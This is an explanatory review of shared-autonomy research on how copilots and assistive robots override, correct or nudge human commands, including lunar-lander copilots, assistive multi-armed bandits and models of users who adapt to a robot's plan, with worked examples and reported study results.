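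The self-adjusting charge should be the most convenient, since it lets a person ask to lose control no more than, say, 10% of the time. The copilot scored well but overrode often whatever the target, even at 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't serve people who want very few overrides. They say this is because the copilot still overrides when the benefit exceeds the charge, and because the method encourages overriding when the rate is below the target. The second reason can't apply at a target of 0, where every override raises the charge and the update never lowers it. More likely, the charge had not grown large enough by the end of training to outweigh the gain from a good landing. The researchers also note that adjusting λ by one small step at a time gives only an approximate solution.

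When the sensor pilot flew towards a fixed landing zone, almost all the overrides under either kind of charge came while the pilot was to one side of the pad and firing a side thruster. The copilot seldom overrode the pilot above the pad, where the pilot pressed nothing, whereas the tolerance rule caused some needless overrides there. This pilot shows which way the pad lies by pressing a side thruster, so the few remaining overrides fell mostly on the presses that a copilot would need if the landing site were hidden.

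### Making the smallest change that is safe enough

Schaff and Walter reversed the problem. Instead of seeking the highest reward within a limit on overrides, their copilot changes the person's commands as little as possible while keeping the reward above a minimum. The craft carries out *h* + *x*, the sum of the person's command and a correction known as a residual. Training looks for the policy that will

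minimise E[‖*x*‖] subject to E[Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ] ≥ *d*

where ‖*x*‖ is the size of the correction and *d* is the minimum. The reward covers only what every pilot wants, such as not crashing or leaving the flight area. Without the first line, a copilot could meet the minimum by cancelling the person's commands and keeping the craft still.

Charging the copilot for the size of each override suits a joystick better than charging it for the number of overrides. The copilot's joystick position will almost never exactly match the pilot's, so a strict count would charge as much for a 1% nudge as for a complete reversal. The drawback of charging by size is that small corrections are hard to notice, and the pilot may mistake their effect for the craft's natural behaviour.

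This copilot also depends less on informative input, because it doesn't infer the pilot's goal. The pilot steers the craft to the goal, and the copilot only keeps it from crashing on the way. Worse commands may send the craft to the wrong place, but they don't make the copilot confident in the wrong goal. Because it doesn't infer goals, the same lander copilot could also help with a task it had never trained on, flying to a target in mid-air. All 16 people who tried this succeeded significantly more often with the copilot than without it.

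However, the smallest change that meets the minimum can still be large. In a drone simulation, a copilot trained on a laggy pilot reduced the crash rate of the same kind of pilot from 23.4% to 0.8%, but it also reduced how often the pilot reached its target from 67.6% to 6.0%. The copilot had to meet a minimum for safety, so it steadied the drone even when that kept it from arriving. When 16 people flew with a copilot trained on imitations of human pilots, 11 crashed significantly less often, but only seven succeeded significantly more often. Tan and colleagues object that choosing *d* requires a deep understanding of the task and the user. Choosing λ for their own fixed penalty requires similar knowledge of the reward.

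### Letting people make some mistakes

A pilot whom the copilot always rescues never finds out what their mistakes would have done. Bragg and Brunskill (2020), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, wanted assistance that would also let people learn a task or keep up their skill at it. Their method, Stochastic Q Bumpers, starts from the cost of the mistake:

Δ = *Q*(*s*, *a*\*) − *Q*(*s*, *h*)

where *a*\* is the expert's best action and *Q* gives the expert's action values. In the version that Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, describe and implement, the copilot obeys if Δ is below a threshold. Above the threshold, it overrides with a probability proportional to Δ. Suppose the threshold is 2 points and the probability is 10% per point. Mistakes that cost 1 point always go through, those that cost 5 go through half the time, and those that cost 10 never do.

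The random element lets people see the effects of some of their moderate mistakes. It also makes the controls less predictable, because the same press in the same situation may work one time and not the next. Drivers who share control of a car under DAgger have the same difficulty, though there the chance of an override doesn't depend on how bad the command was.

Bragg and Brunskill report much better learning in several tasks, including a complex flight task. But the method assumes that the student learns by Q-learning, and Srivastava and colleagues doubt that this describes people. In their own lander simulation, for example, the simulated student's record of each step contains the action the craft carried out, not the one the student wanted. So when the student presses the wrong key and the copilot's action gets a good result, the student can't conclude that the key was right, which is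 the mistake the researchers worry people will make.

### The assumption that pilots don't react

The simulated pilots that Tan and colleagues used, like the earlier ones, don't react to overrides. An appendix to the paper contains the step where this assumption enters. A learning copilot needs to know how likely each new situation is after it acts, and for a copilot the new situation includes the person's next suggestion. If *s*′ is the next state of the game and *h*′ the next suggestion, then

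Pr(*s*′, *h*′ | *s*, *h*, *a*)

= Pr(*h*′ | *s*′, *s*, *h*, *a*) × Pr(*s*′ | *s*, *h*, *a*)

= Pr(*h*′ | *s*′) × Pr(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)

The second line follows from the rules of probability and assumes nothing about people. The third line drops *h* from the right-hand factor, which is reasonable because the craft responds only to the action that the copilot carries out. It also drops *s*, *h* and *a* from the left-hand factor, so the next suggestion depends only on where the craft is now. An override is a step on which *a* differs from *h*, so without those two variables the formula gives the same next key press whether the pilot has just been overridden or obeyed. The researchers assumed this when they defined their model; they did not infer it from watching people.

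In the budget method, the copilot already has the information needed to relax this assumption. The starting budget minus the remaining one equals the number of overrides so far in the round. The derivation drops the budget from the person's side of the formula, but writing Pr(*h*′ | *s*′, *b*′) would restore it.

The other methods would need an extra entry in the state. A simple choice is a running override rate, *m*, updated at every step:

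*m*′ = (1 − κ)*m* + κ*I*

where κ sets how quickly old overrides fade. With κ = 0.1, ten overrides in a row raise *m* from 0 to 0.65, and ten obeyed presses then lower it to 0.23. The person's part of the formula becomes Pr(*h*′ | *s*′, *m*′). The copilot can compute *m*′ from what it already has, so the usual learning methods still work. A single number can't cover everything, since people may also react to which press the copilot overrode and whether they noticed.

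If overriding makes people's input worse, a copilot that tracks *m* will predict lower future rewards whenever *m* rises, which gives it a reason to override less even without a charge. The charge λ is a fixed substitute for that expected loss, but the loss should vary during a round. It would be large while the copilot still needs the pilot's input to locate the flags, and small once the craft is settling between them. The copilot could learn this only if the simulated pilots it trains with react to *m*, and making them react realistically would require measuring how people's key presses change with the override rate.

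Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, include such a reaction in a related problem, in which the assistant makes suggestions and the person decides. In their general model, the probability that the person accepts a suggestion can depend on everything that has happened so far. Their complete solution covers only the simpler case in which it doesn't depend on the past. Even there, recommending the best action can backfire. In their example, the person can turn left for a safe half point or turn right and face a second choice, where right wins a point and left loses one. Alone, the person turns left and gets 0.5. If the assistant recommends right both times and the person accepts each suggestion with probability *q*, the average result is

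(1 − *q*)/2 + *q*²

because a person who rejects the second suggestion chooses at random. At *q* = 0.3 this comes to 0.44, less than the person earns without help. The advice only improves on 0.5 if *q* is above one half.

In another simulation, the person became less and less willing to accept suggestions. The assistant, which could also stay silent, learned to save its suggestions for critical situations. A copilot that accounted for people's reactions to being overridden might learn to ration its overrides in the same way. In another test, the assistant's performance suffered most when it greatly overestimated how readily the person would accept suggestions. This resembles a system stopping too soon because it still assumes that nine in ten key presses are correct.

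### Why a low count can mislead

The number of overrides can be a poor measure of how much they mislead the pilot. Suppose a pilot drifts past the flags and presses left at the last moment, when only a push to the right would save the landing. The copilot pushes right and the craft comes down between the flags. That is only one override, but the pilot has just seen a press to the left end in a perfect landing. In another round, the copilot overrides ten separate presses high above the ground, each for a single step of 20 milliseconds. That is too short for the pilot to see and react to, and the craft ends up almost where it would have been anyway, so the pilot has probably learned nothing false from the ten overrides.

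Charges may even make the first kind of round more common, because they encourage the copilot to save its overrides for the pilot's most serious mistakes. That makes sense for preventing crashes, but those overrides also have the most striking results, so a pilot who credits the results to the wrong key may remember that association well.

McMahan and colleagues object to uniform charges for a different reason. They argue that overriding isn't bad in itself and that a copilot should be charged only for unnecessary overrides. Their selective copilot has no charge, and overrides only when its action is better for every place the pilot might want to land. But it overrides even if its action is only a tenth of a point better for all nine landing sites. Requiring the action to be better by at least λ for every site would combine the two ideas, ruling out trivial overrides as well as those that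 hide the pilot's goal.

The number and size of overrides don't show whether a person's input is still informative. If designers measured the share of presses that point towards the flags, as in the test proposed earlier for different tolerances, they could choose the charge that keeps this share high instead of guessing how many overrides a person can tolerate.

### Newer copilots and the people who use them

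*To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced the diffusion copilot that McMahan and colleagues built on. Its designers choose how much noise it adds to the pilot's command. With little noise, the command stays close to what the pilot wanted but may still be a bad one. With a lot of noise, the result looks like an expert's action but keeps little of the original command. In a simple task with two possible goals, simulated pilots always wanted the left one. At the highest noise setting, the craft went left and right equally often.

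Yoneda and colleagues trained this copilot on expert flights, so training needed neither a simulated pilot nor a reward. But they tested it with simulated laggy and noisy pilots, so they again assumed that people don't react to the copilot. When they varied the noise level that controls how much the copilot helps, success rose with more help, peaked, and then fell as the copilot lost information about the goal. If real pilots' commands get worse as help increases, the best setting for them is probably lower than these tests suggest.

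Seventeen people then flew with and without the copilot, not knowing which was which. Their success rate in the lander game rose from 1.8% to 32.4% with the copilot. The simulated pilots had improved more, from about 21% to 68% for the noisy one and 75% for the laggy one. The people started out much worse, which may explain the difference. The study compared success rates, crash rates and participants' ratings, so it can't show whether people gave different commands with the copilot.

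Researchers still use surrogates that don't react to being overridden. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) trains a residual copilot for robot arms with a surrogate operator that searches recordings of real operators for similar situations and bases its commands on them. These commands are more realistic than those of a laggy pilot, but they still depend on the state of the task and not on how often the copilot has corrected the operator.

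*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) compares more kinds of help. Its copilot, BRACE, gives little help while its estimate of the person's goal is uncertain and more as the estimate becomes more certain. The level of help averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and later rose to 0.74. People therefore have the most control when their commands are most useful for working out the goal. Participants succeeded 72.1% of the time without help, 86.8% when they set the level of help themselves, 92.5% with McMahan and colleagues' selective copilot and 98.3% with BRACE. Like the success rates in the 2018 lander study, these figures don't separate the quality of people's commands from the copilot's corrections.

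Srivastava and colleagues came closer to measuring people's own input. They had 30 people drive a simulated racing car and another 30 park a simulated car. Everyone drove unassisted, practised in one of three ways, and then drove unassisted again. One group practised alone. A second practised with a fixed blend of 80% an expert program's commands and 20% the driver's. The third used the researchers' method, Proximal State Nudging.

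This method estimates how much a person could learn in each situation by comparing the results they would get with and without help. The difference is small if the situation is so easy that they need no help, or so hard that help barely improves their results. The copilot steers people towards situations where the difference is large, and then helps less. It multiplies the expert's usual share of control by (1 − φ), where φ is the estimate for the situation, between 0 and 1. With a usual share of 0.8 and φ = 0.75, the expert's share falls to 0.2.

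A copilot penalized for each override would tend to save its overrides for situations where help makes a large difference to the result, because that difference makes an override worth the penalty. These include many of the situations in which Proximal State Nudging leaves people more to themselves. Stochastic Q Bumpers also overrides most where a mistake would do the most harm.

In the racing task, the group that used Proximal State Nudging improved their unassisted lap times about five times as much as the group that practised with the fixed blend. The group that practised alone improved their lap times most, but had more than twice as many collisions in practice as either assisted group. The group that practised alone also improved less than the nudged group at driving smoothly and following an expert's path. In the parking task, nudging improved parking more than seven times as much as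 the fixed blend when the car started at an unfamiliar angle. When the car started at a familiar angle, the differences were mostly not significant.

The smoothness score is the most relevant here because it measures how abruptly people moved the controls, not how well the car did, and on unassisted laps those movements were entirely their own. The study therefore shows that the kind of help people get in practice can change their own input, at least shortly afterwards. But each group had only ten people, and the racing drivers practised for just two laps. The researchers measured input after the help had stopped, so the results don't show what people's commands were like while the program was altering them. The researchers also present the work as a remedy for skill atrophy, but their comparison shows that people learned less with the fixed blend, not that they lost skill they already had.

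## A helper that chooses for a person who is still learning what they like

Unlike the lander pilot, who knows from the start where the flags are, people often don't know what they want until they have tried a few things. Someone might rearrange a desk several times before settling on a layout. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the problem of helping such a person. The robot may override any request, and in one case it can override every request and still learn everything the person has learned.

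### A bandit with a robot in the middle

In a multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, a player repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms. Each pull of an arm pays a random reward, and the player doesn't know the arms' averages in advance. Regret measures what the player loses by not pulling the best arm every time:

*R*(*T*) = Σ (μ\* − μ(*a*ₜ))

The sum runs over rounds 1 to *T*. μ\* is the best arm's average reward, and μ(*a*ₜ) is the average reward of the arm pulled in round *t*.

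In an invented example, an office coffee machine offers two blends. One person likes blend A on 80% of mornings and blend B on 40%, and each cup they like is worth one point. Each cup of B therefore adds 0.4 points of regret. Someone who doesn't know these percentages has to drink some B to find out. With the best strategies, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Researchers call a strategy consistent if its average regret per round falls to zero in the long run.

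Chan and colleagues put a robot between the player and the arms. In each round:

1. The person suggests an arm, based on the earlier pulls and their rewards.
2. The robot pulls that arm or a different one, based on its record of suggestions and pulls.
3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and what it paid. The robot doesn't see the reward.

The coffee machine has a record of what the person asked for and what it brewed, but not of whether they liked it. It can always match the person's own results by brewing whatever they ask for. The person and the machine together can't beat the best possible player choosing alone, because the machine never has more information about the rewards than that player would.

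### People who know what they like, and people who are finding out

Someone who already knows their preferences is easy to help, even if they often press the wrong button. Suppose that each request is independent of the others and names the best arm with probability *f*\*, and any other arm *i* with a lower probability *f*ᵢ. The robot counts the requests and pulls the arm with the most. The chance that a wrong arm still leads after *t* rounds shrinks exponentially with *t*. Adding up these chances gives a limit on regret that holds however long the game lasts:

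E[*R*(*T*)] ≤ Σ (μ\* − μᵢ) / (√*f*\* − √*f*ᵢ)²

The sum covers every arm except the best one. With the two blends, a person who presses the right button 90% of the time loses at most 1 point in total, and a person who presses it 60% of the time loses at most about 20.

The same robot can fail with a person who is still learning. Chan and colleagues prove this for a choice between one arm of known value and one of unknown value, made by a greedy learner, who always asks for whichever has the best average so far. Suppose the machine also makes tea, which the person knows is worth half a point, and a new blend that is worth one point on 70% of mornings and nothing on the rest. The person tries the blend first and has a 30% chance of disliking it. If they do, its average is zero, so they ask for tea. Each drink now has one request, and if the machine settles ties in favour of the latest request,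 it makes tea. The person learns nothing about the blend from drinking tea, so they keep asking for tea and the machine keeps making it. They lose an average of 0.2 points every morning compared with drinking the blend. If ties went to the blend instead, two bad cups in a row would have the same result, and that happens 9% of the time.

A greedy learner would fall into this trap even without the robot. The robot mistakenly treats repeated requests for tea as independent evidence, when they all result from the same one or two bad cups.

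Overriding a person who is stuck asking for a worse option can help them discover a better one, which makes their later requests better evidence of what they like. In another of the proofs, the robot pulls each arm on scheduled rounds that continue forever but become increasingly rare, and otherwise pulls the person's most frequent suggestion. The machine might brew the new blend on mornings 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, whatever the person asks for. That makes only ten scheduled cups in the first 1,000 mornings, so the average loss per morning falls towards zero, but the person keeps gaining experience of the blend. Their average for it eventually approaches 0.7, they start asking for it, and in time it becomes their most frequent request. The proof requires only that the person suggest the arm with the best average more often than any other.

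Simulated robots have learned this kind of exploration through training. Chan and colleagues trained a neural network for a variant in which the robot decides, before hearing a suggestion, whether to pull an arm or let the person choose. The network learned to start by pulling the arms about equally often, which gave the person a fair sample. It then let the person choose for a while, and finally pulled the arm it judged best. A network trained to help people who already knew their preferences skipped the sampling. The robot's exploration doesn't override the person, because it acts before they make a suggestion.

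### A poor strategy that tells the robot everything

"Win-stay, lose-shift" is a simple strategy for rewards of 1 or 0. The player stays with the last arm if it paid 1 and switches to another at random if it paid 0:

*h*ₜ = *a*ₜ₋₁ if *r*ₜ₋₁ = 1, and a random other arm if *r*ₜ₋₁ = 0

where *h*ₜ is the suggestion, *a*ₜ₋₁ the last arm pulled and *r*ₜ₋₁ its reward. A person who plays this way alone never settles down. They leave blend A after 20% of cups and blend B after 60%, so they drink A on three quarters of mornings and lose an average of 0.1 points a morning, however long they go on.

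With the right robot, though, this person does as well as the best possible player. The robot can infer each reward by comparing the person's next suggestion with the arm it just pulled. If the person suggests the same arm, the reward was 1, and if they suggest another, it was 0. The robot can then follow the best known bandit strategy as if it had seen every reward itself.

In an example covering two mornings, the machine starts by assuming that every success rate is equally likely for each blend, so it estimates both rates at 1/2. After that, its estimate for a blend is (liked cups + 1) / (total cups + 2), counting only cups of that blend.

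- On Monday the person asks for A, but the machine brews B. The person sees that it is B and likes it, so on Tuesday they ask for B. The machine brewed B and the person wants B again, so it records a liked cup and raises its estimate for B to 2/3.
- On Tuesday it overrides the request for B and brews A. The person dislikes it, so on Wednesday they ask for B. The machine brewed A and the person doesn't want A again, so it records a disliked cup and lowers its estimate for A to 1/3.

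The robot has overridden both requests and still inferred both rewards correctly. Overriding therefore doesn't always make people's input less informative, which contradicts a broad version of the claim about copilots. It is harmless here because the person sees what the robot did and the robot knows exactly how the person will respond.

Suggestions can be useful even when they are bad advice. Chan and colleagues mention a person who suggests arm 1 after every reward of 1 and arm 0 after every reward of 0, regardless of which arm produced the reward. A robot that followed these suggestions would do badly, but one that knew this rule could infer every reward from them.

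### How much the suggestions have to tell

No robot can reliably find the best arm unless the suggestions contain enough information. Suppose that each of *N* arms is equally likely to be the best, and that the robot pulls a wrong arm in a given round with probability at most *f*. Chan and colleagues prove that the suggestions so far must then contain at least

(1 − *f*) log₂ *N* − 1

bits of information about which arm is best. The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing. Identifying one arm out of *N* takes log₂ *N* bits. A robot that is sometimes wrong can leave part of this unresolved: at most one bit for whether its choice is right, and *f* log₂(*N* − 1) bits for which other arm is best if it isn't. The suggestions have to supply the rest.

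With 16 arms and an error rate of 10%, they must supply at least 2.6 bits. With two arms and the same error rate, the formula gives a meaningless minimum of −0.1 bits because the proof rounds the first allowance up to a full bit. The exact allowance is 0.47 bits, so the real minimum is 0.53 bits. One press in the two-site example carries the same amount when the pilot is right nine times in ten.

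The person can learn which arms they like only from the pulls and rewards they have seen. If the robot always pulls the arm it currently thinks best, the person learns nothing about the others and has nothing to report about them. Chan and colleagues conclude that such a robot can't keep regret down to logarithmic growth. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that plan ahead, leading people into situations where their next action will show their goals more clearly.

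In simulated games, Chan and colleagues measured how much the suggestions in the first five rounds revealed about the best arm. Across the strategies tested, the pair's regret tended to be lower when the suggestions revealed more, with a correlation of −0.82. Simulated people with less random strategies were generally easier to help.

Inferring rewards is harder for a helper that can only watch. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, prove that when an observer estimates an arm's average reward from a learner's choices, the worst-case error is at least 1/(16√*n*), where *n* is the expected number of times the learner pulls that arm, provided *n* is at least 1. Good learners soon stop pulling poor arms, so *n* stays small and the observer can't tell exactly how poor those arms are. A learner who tries arms at random for a fixed period and then sticks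 with the best one reveals nothing about the rewards during that period, because the choices don't depend on them. A robot that can override the person can pull a neglected arm more often, but it still needs the person's suggestions to find out what reward the arm gave.

A recommender that can only make offers also does worse because it lacks information. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a user who accepts or rejects each offer and keeps the resulting rewards private. The user estimates a range of plausible values for each item, and rejects an item only if its whole range lies below that of some other item. A rejection therefore gives the system more information than an acceptance, which shows only that the item isn't clearly worse than the others.

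Early rejections may be mistaken, because the user has tried so little. The system in this study collects acceptances until the user has enough experience, and only then starts to eliminate what they reject. In the standard version of the model, it waits for 2*K*/δ acceptances, where *K* is the number of items and δ is the permitted chance of picking the wrong one. With ten items, that is 200 acceptances for a 10% chance of error and 2,000 for 1%. A system that saw the rewards would need only about twice as many trials for the same reduction in error. Yao and colleagues prove that no system that sees only acceptances and rejections can avoid this faster growth.

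### When the robot assumes the wrong strategy

Win-stay, lose-shift helps the robot only if the robot models the person as playing it. Chan and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't, using 50-round games with four arms that each paid 1 or 0, with a success rate drawn at random. They trained a neural network to help one kind of simulated person at a time. They used the rewards to update the network during training, but its only inputs were the person's suggestions and its own pulls.

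With the right network, the win-stay, lose-shift player had a regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted strategy. Chan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to imperfect training. The network had added 3.75 points, so the player's regret without it must have been about 7.

They then paired each kind of person with networks trained for other kinds. The table shows how much the total reward changed compared with no help:

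| Person's actual strategy | Robot assumes the right strategy | Robot assumes a mostly greedy learner | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy, 10% random | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

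Thompson sampling picks each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. The upper-credible-limit strategy, which researchers use as a model of human play, favours arms that are promising or uncertain. The Gittins index is close to the best possible strategy, so a robot can add almost nothing to the choices of a person who follows it, and the robot's own imperfections do harm.

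Assuming that the person already knew their preferences made the robot overconfident and did harm in every case but one. In a separate test, an observer who made this assumption estimated the rewards less accurately after five choices than before the first, for three of the five learning strategies. But a robot trained to help a mostly greedy learner helped every learner except the Gittins player, so the robot didn't always have to be trained for the learner's exact strategy. Mostly greedy learners, however, benefited only from a robot trained for them.

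Real people differ in how they explore. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) had 52 people play a game with six slot machines and 30 pulls, in which a program suggested machines and the person chose. Twenty-one people tried nearly every machine early on and then settled on one or two. The other 31 kept exploring at about the same rate throughout. A program that explored less as the game went on gave 57% of the first group their best score, but only 16% of the second. In the second group, 39% did best with a mostly greedy program, although that program did worse when playing alone, with a regret of 36 against 22 for the one that explored less over time.

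These people changed their minds after seeing a suggestion only about once in 30 pulls, but the suggestions influenced their later choices. Without suggestions, people took an average of 5.4 pulls to choose an arm that the better program would have suggested, compared with less than two when they could see its suggestions. This delayed influence would mislead a robot that treats each choice as evidence about the last reward, because the person may be following advice from several rounds earlier.

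One way round the problem is to assume less about the strategy. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover what the learner currently believes about the arms instead of their true averages. They assume a broad family of learners who choose arm *a* with probability

*q*ₐ = *v*((μₐ − κ)/σₐ)

where μₐ is the learner's estimate for the arm, σₐ is their uncertainty about it, *v* is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and κ makes the probabilities add up to one. An observer who knows *q*ₐ can run this formula backwards to find the difference between the estimates. The uncertainties follow from the record of pulls, provided that the observer knows how uncertain the learner was at the start and how noisy the rewards are. The method also works, less accurately, for learners who only roughly follow the formula.

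The method stops working once the learner settles on one arm. Suppose there are two arms, each σₐ is 0.2, and *v* is the cumulative normal curve. If the learner chooses the first arm 70% of the time, they believe it is better by about 0.21. If the observer misjudges this rate as 71%, the estimate changes by only about 0.01. At 98%, the believed difference is about 0.82, and misjudging the rate as 99% changes the estimate by 0.11. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which the learner is still choosing between arms, so a robot has to estimate how strongly someone prefers their favourite before they choose it out of habit.

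Correcting a person's bias may not help them, even if the robot accurately models that bias. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, simulated people who give losses more weight than gains and overestimate small probabilities. Their robot saw a label for each reward, but not how much the person valued it. It inferred values that would explain the person's choices under an assumed bias, then chose the arm that looked best without that bias.

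| Average total reward over 300 rounds | Biased person alone | Person with robot | Unbiased program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky arm is better | 81.98 | 84.12 | 100.44 |
| Safe arm is better | 161.41 | 159.18 | 155.94 |

When the risky arm was better, the robot closed only about an eighth of the gap to the unbiased program, and its gain narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.058). When the safe arm was better, the person's caution happened to help, and correcting it significantly lowered the total. The robot also knew the exact size of the bias, which it wouldn't know with a real person.

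### Overrides that the person can't see

The coffee example depends on the person knowing which blend they are drinking. Chan and colleagues don't consider what happens if the person doesn't know. Suppose the machine stops printing the blend on the cup. The person still plays win-stay, lose-shift, but assumes they got what they asked for, so they repeat their request after a good cup and change it after a bad one. The machine still compares each request with the blend it last brewed, as if the person knew what it was.

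If the person asks for A, there are four cases:

| Machine brews | Person likes it? | Next request if the cup has a label | Next request if it doesn't | What the machine concludes without a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | A | A | Liked A (right) |
| A | No | B | B | Disliked A (right) |
| B | Yes | B | A | Disliked B (wrong) |
| B | No | A | B | Liked B (wrong) |

Whenever the machine overrides a request, it gets the person's reaction to the cup backwards, though it infers the reaction correctly when it obeys. If it tries B only by overriding requests for A, it will estimate that the person likes B on 60% of mornings, when the true figure is 40%. More data won't correct this, and the requests won't reveal the error, since either request is possible after any cup. With three blends, the error is less regular. If the machine overrides a request and the cup is bad, the person switches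 to one of two other blends at random, so the machine infers the reaction correctly half the time.

The requests still contain as much information as before. A machine that accounted for the missing labels would compare each request with the person's previous one and interpret all four cases correctly. It could find out which rule applies by brewing a blend it has already learned the person nearly always likes when they have asked for the other one. A person who sees the label will usually ask for that blend next, and one who doesn't will repeat their request.

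This easy repair works because a win-stay, lose-shift player remembers only the last cup. Hidden overrides do more lasting damage to people who keep track of averages, because the two blends get mixed up in their memory. If the machine secretly swaps the blend on a quarter of all requests, a person who asks for A likes the cup 70% of the time, and one who asks for B likes it 50% of the time. The difference falls from 40 percentage points to 20, so they need about four times as many cups to notice it. In general, swapping a share *m* of the requests multiplies the difference by 1 − 2*m*. At one half, both blends seem equally good, so the person can't form a preference for the better one, and teaching the machine how they respond can't supply it.

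Labels may not fully solve the problem, because people can react differently to a result they didn't choose. In *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning*, participants learned faster from free choices than from instructed ones. Mittelstädt, Mackenzie and Leuthold (2024), in *The influence of reward and loss outcomes after free- and forced-tasks*, found that people switched tasks more often after a forced task. In two of the four experiments, rewards also affected switching more after freely chosen tasks. Neither study involved a robot overriding a request, but the same effects would make win-stay, lose-shift choices a weaker signal of whether the person liked the last result.

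Suppose that after an override, the person asks for the machine's blend again following only 60% of good cups and 20% of bad ones, and otherwise switches. A machine that treated every switch as a sign of a bad cup would misread four good cups in ten. If good and bad cups were equally common, a switch would be only twice as likely to follow a bad cup as a good one. A machine that knew these percentages could still learn from the requests, but it would need more of them.

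Besides showing what it did, a robot can show what it has inferred the person wants. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024) reports that people sharing control of a robot arm are then more likely to correct it when it has inferred the wrong task, and more likely to let go when it has inferred the right one. The robot can therefore treat letting go as confirmation that it inferred the right task.

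### From choosing to steering

These proofs don't refute the claim that Reddy and colleagues made about copilots, because that claim concerns people controlling something in real time. Steering takes skill, unlike naming a blend, which a person can do as well after a hundred overrides as after none. An override can make a pilot worse at steering without changing where they want to go.

Pilots also lack the time that coffee drinkers have. At two corrections a second, the lander game runs about 25 steps between corrections, and some of those steps may carry out the pilot's key press while others don't. The pilot sees only the combined movement. Even if the display marked every override, the marks would flash by too fast for the pilot to work out which part of the movement was theirs. Many overrides in fast control are therefore hidden from the pilot, even when nobody means to hide them.

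The effects of an action also last longer with the lander than in the bandit. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that every round of their bandit starts afresh, so a bad cup on Monday doesn't change what is on offer on Tuesday. A badly timed burst of the engine leaves the lander tumbling, and because the pilot's next press has to correct for that, it can't serve as a clean report on the last action.

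The pilot already knows the goal, so the closest case in the bandit is the person who knows their preferences. The proof for that person treats the reliability of their requests as fixed, so the bandit leaves out any effect that overriding has on it. If constant overriding lowered reliability from 90% to 60%, the limit on total regret would rise from 1 point to about 20, as in the blend example.

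Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, apply the idea of modelling a learner to continuous control. Their robot learns how people revise their understanding of the controls, then alters people's commands in order to teach them. The arm carries out an equal mix of the two commands:

*u* = 0.5*u*ᵣ + 0.5*u*ₕ

where *u*ᵣ is the robot's command and *u*ₕ is the person's. The robot loses reward for any error in the person's estimate of how the arm responds, and for any difference between *u* and *u*ₕ. It therefore has a reason to alter commands while the person is still mistaken and to stop once they understand.

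The model assumes that people overlook the robot's contribution and attribute the whole movement to the arm. The same mistake made the unlabelled cups misleading, but here the robot accounts for it and uses it to teach. In simulations, this robot corrected people's idea of the controls faster than practising alone did, and faster than a robot that disturbed their commands at random. One simulated learner ignored small surprises, and in the robot-arm task the robot had to keep altering that learner's commands instead of gradually withdrawing.

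Ten people then steered a real robot arm around four targets by pointing a finger at a webcam, while software made the arm drift to one side. Each person practised once with the teaching robot and once without it, and the drift went in a different direction each time. The teaching robot exaggerated the drift at first, which made it easier to notice. People's own commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones with the teaching robot than without it (*p* = 0.001). This is direct evidence that altering people's commands can improve their input in continuous control, even when they have no time to reason about each step.

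The result has limits. Tian and colleagues compared commands during practice, when the robot was also moving the arm, so people in the two conditions faced different positions. Each run lasted about a minute, and participants noticed no improvement in their control or understanding. The model of how people learn was built from recordings of 12 other people and described an average learner. Tian and colleagues warn that if a person has a bias the model doesn't represent, the robot may influence them in ways nobody intended. For example, if the drift is exaggerated, a person who learns faster than the model predicts could end up correcting for a drift larger than the real one.

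## How people change their input as a robot resists, helps or fails to respond

Suppose someone pushes a joystick to the left and the robot arm moves right. They may lose track of which movements are theirs, as the lander player does, or decide that the robot has the better plan and push right as well. They may also let go, either because the robot is managing without them or because they no longer expect it to obey. The joystick signal changes in each case, but for a different reason. A person who has given up still wants the arm to go left, unlike one who let go because the job was going well and who needs nothing more from the robot.

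### Users who adopt the robot's plan

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) models a user who, unlike the simulated lander pilots, may change their mind when the robot disagrees. The user has a joystick and wants a robot arm to clear two bottles off a table. The robot treats the joystick input as evidence of which bottle the user wants, then chooses the arm's movement itself. It also has information that one bottle is the better choice, perhaps because the other is too heavy.

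The model describes each user by their adaptability, *A*, a number from 0 to 1. If the user wants the left bottle and believes the robot is heading for the right one, they switch to the right bottle with probability *A* and otherwise insist on the left. The user has to guess the robot's aim from its last movement, so the chance of a switch at each step is

*A* × P(robot is heading for the right bottle | its last movement)

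A movement straight ahead suits both bottles equally, so the probability in the formula is one half. After a clear movement to the right, it is close to 1.

The robot estimates both *A* and the user's current goal. It keeps a probability for each pairing of one of two goals with one of five values of *A*, and updates these probabilities after each joystick movement. If the arm moves right, low values of *A* become more likely when the user still pushes left, and high values become more likely when the user starts pushing right.

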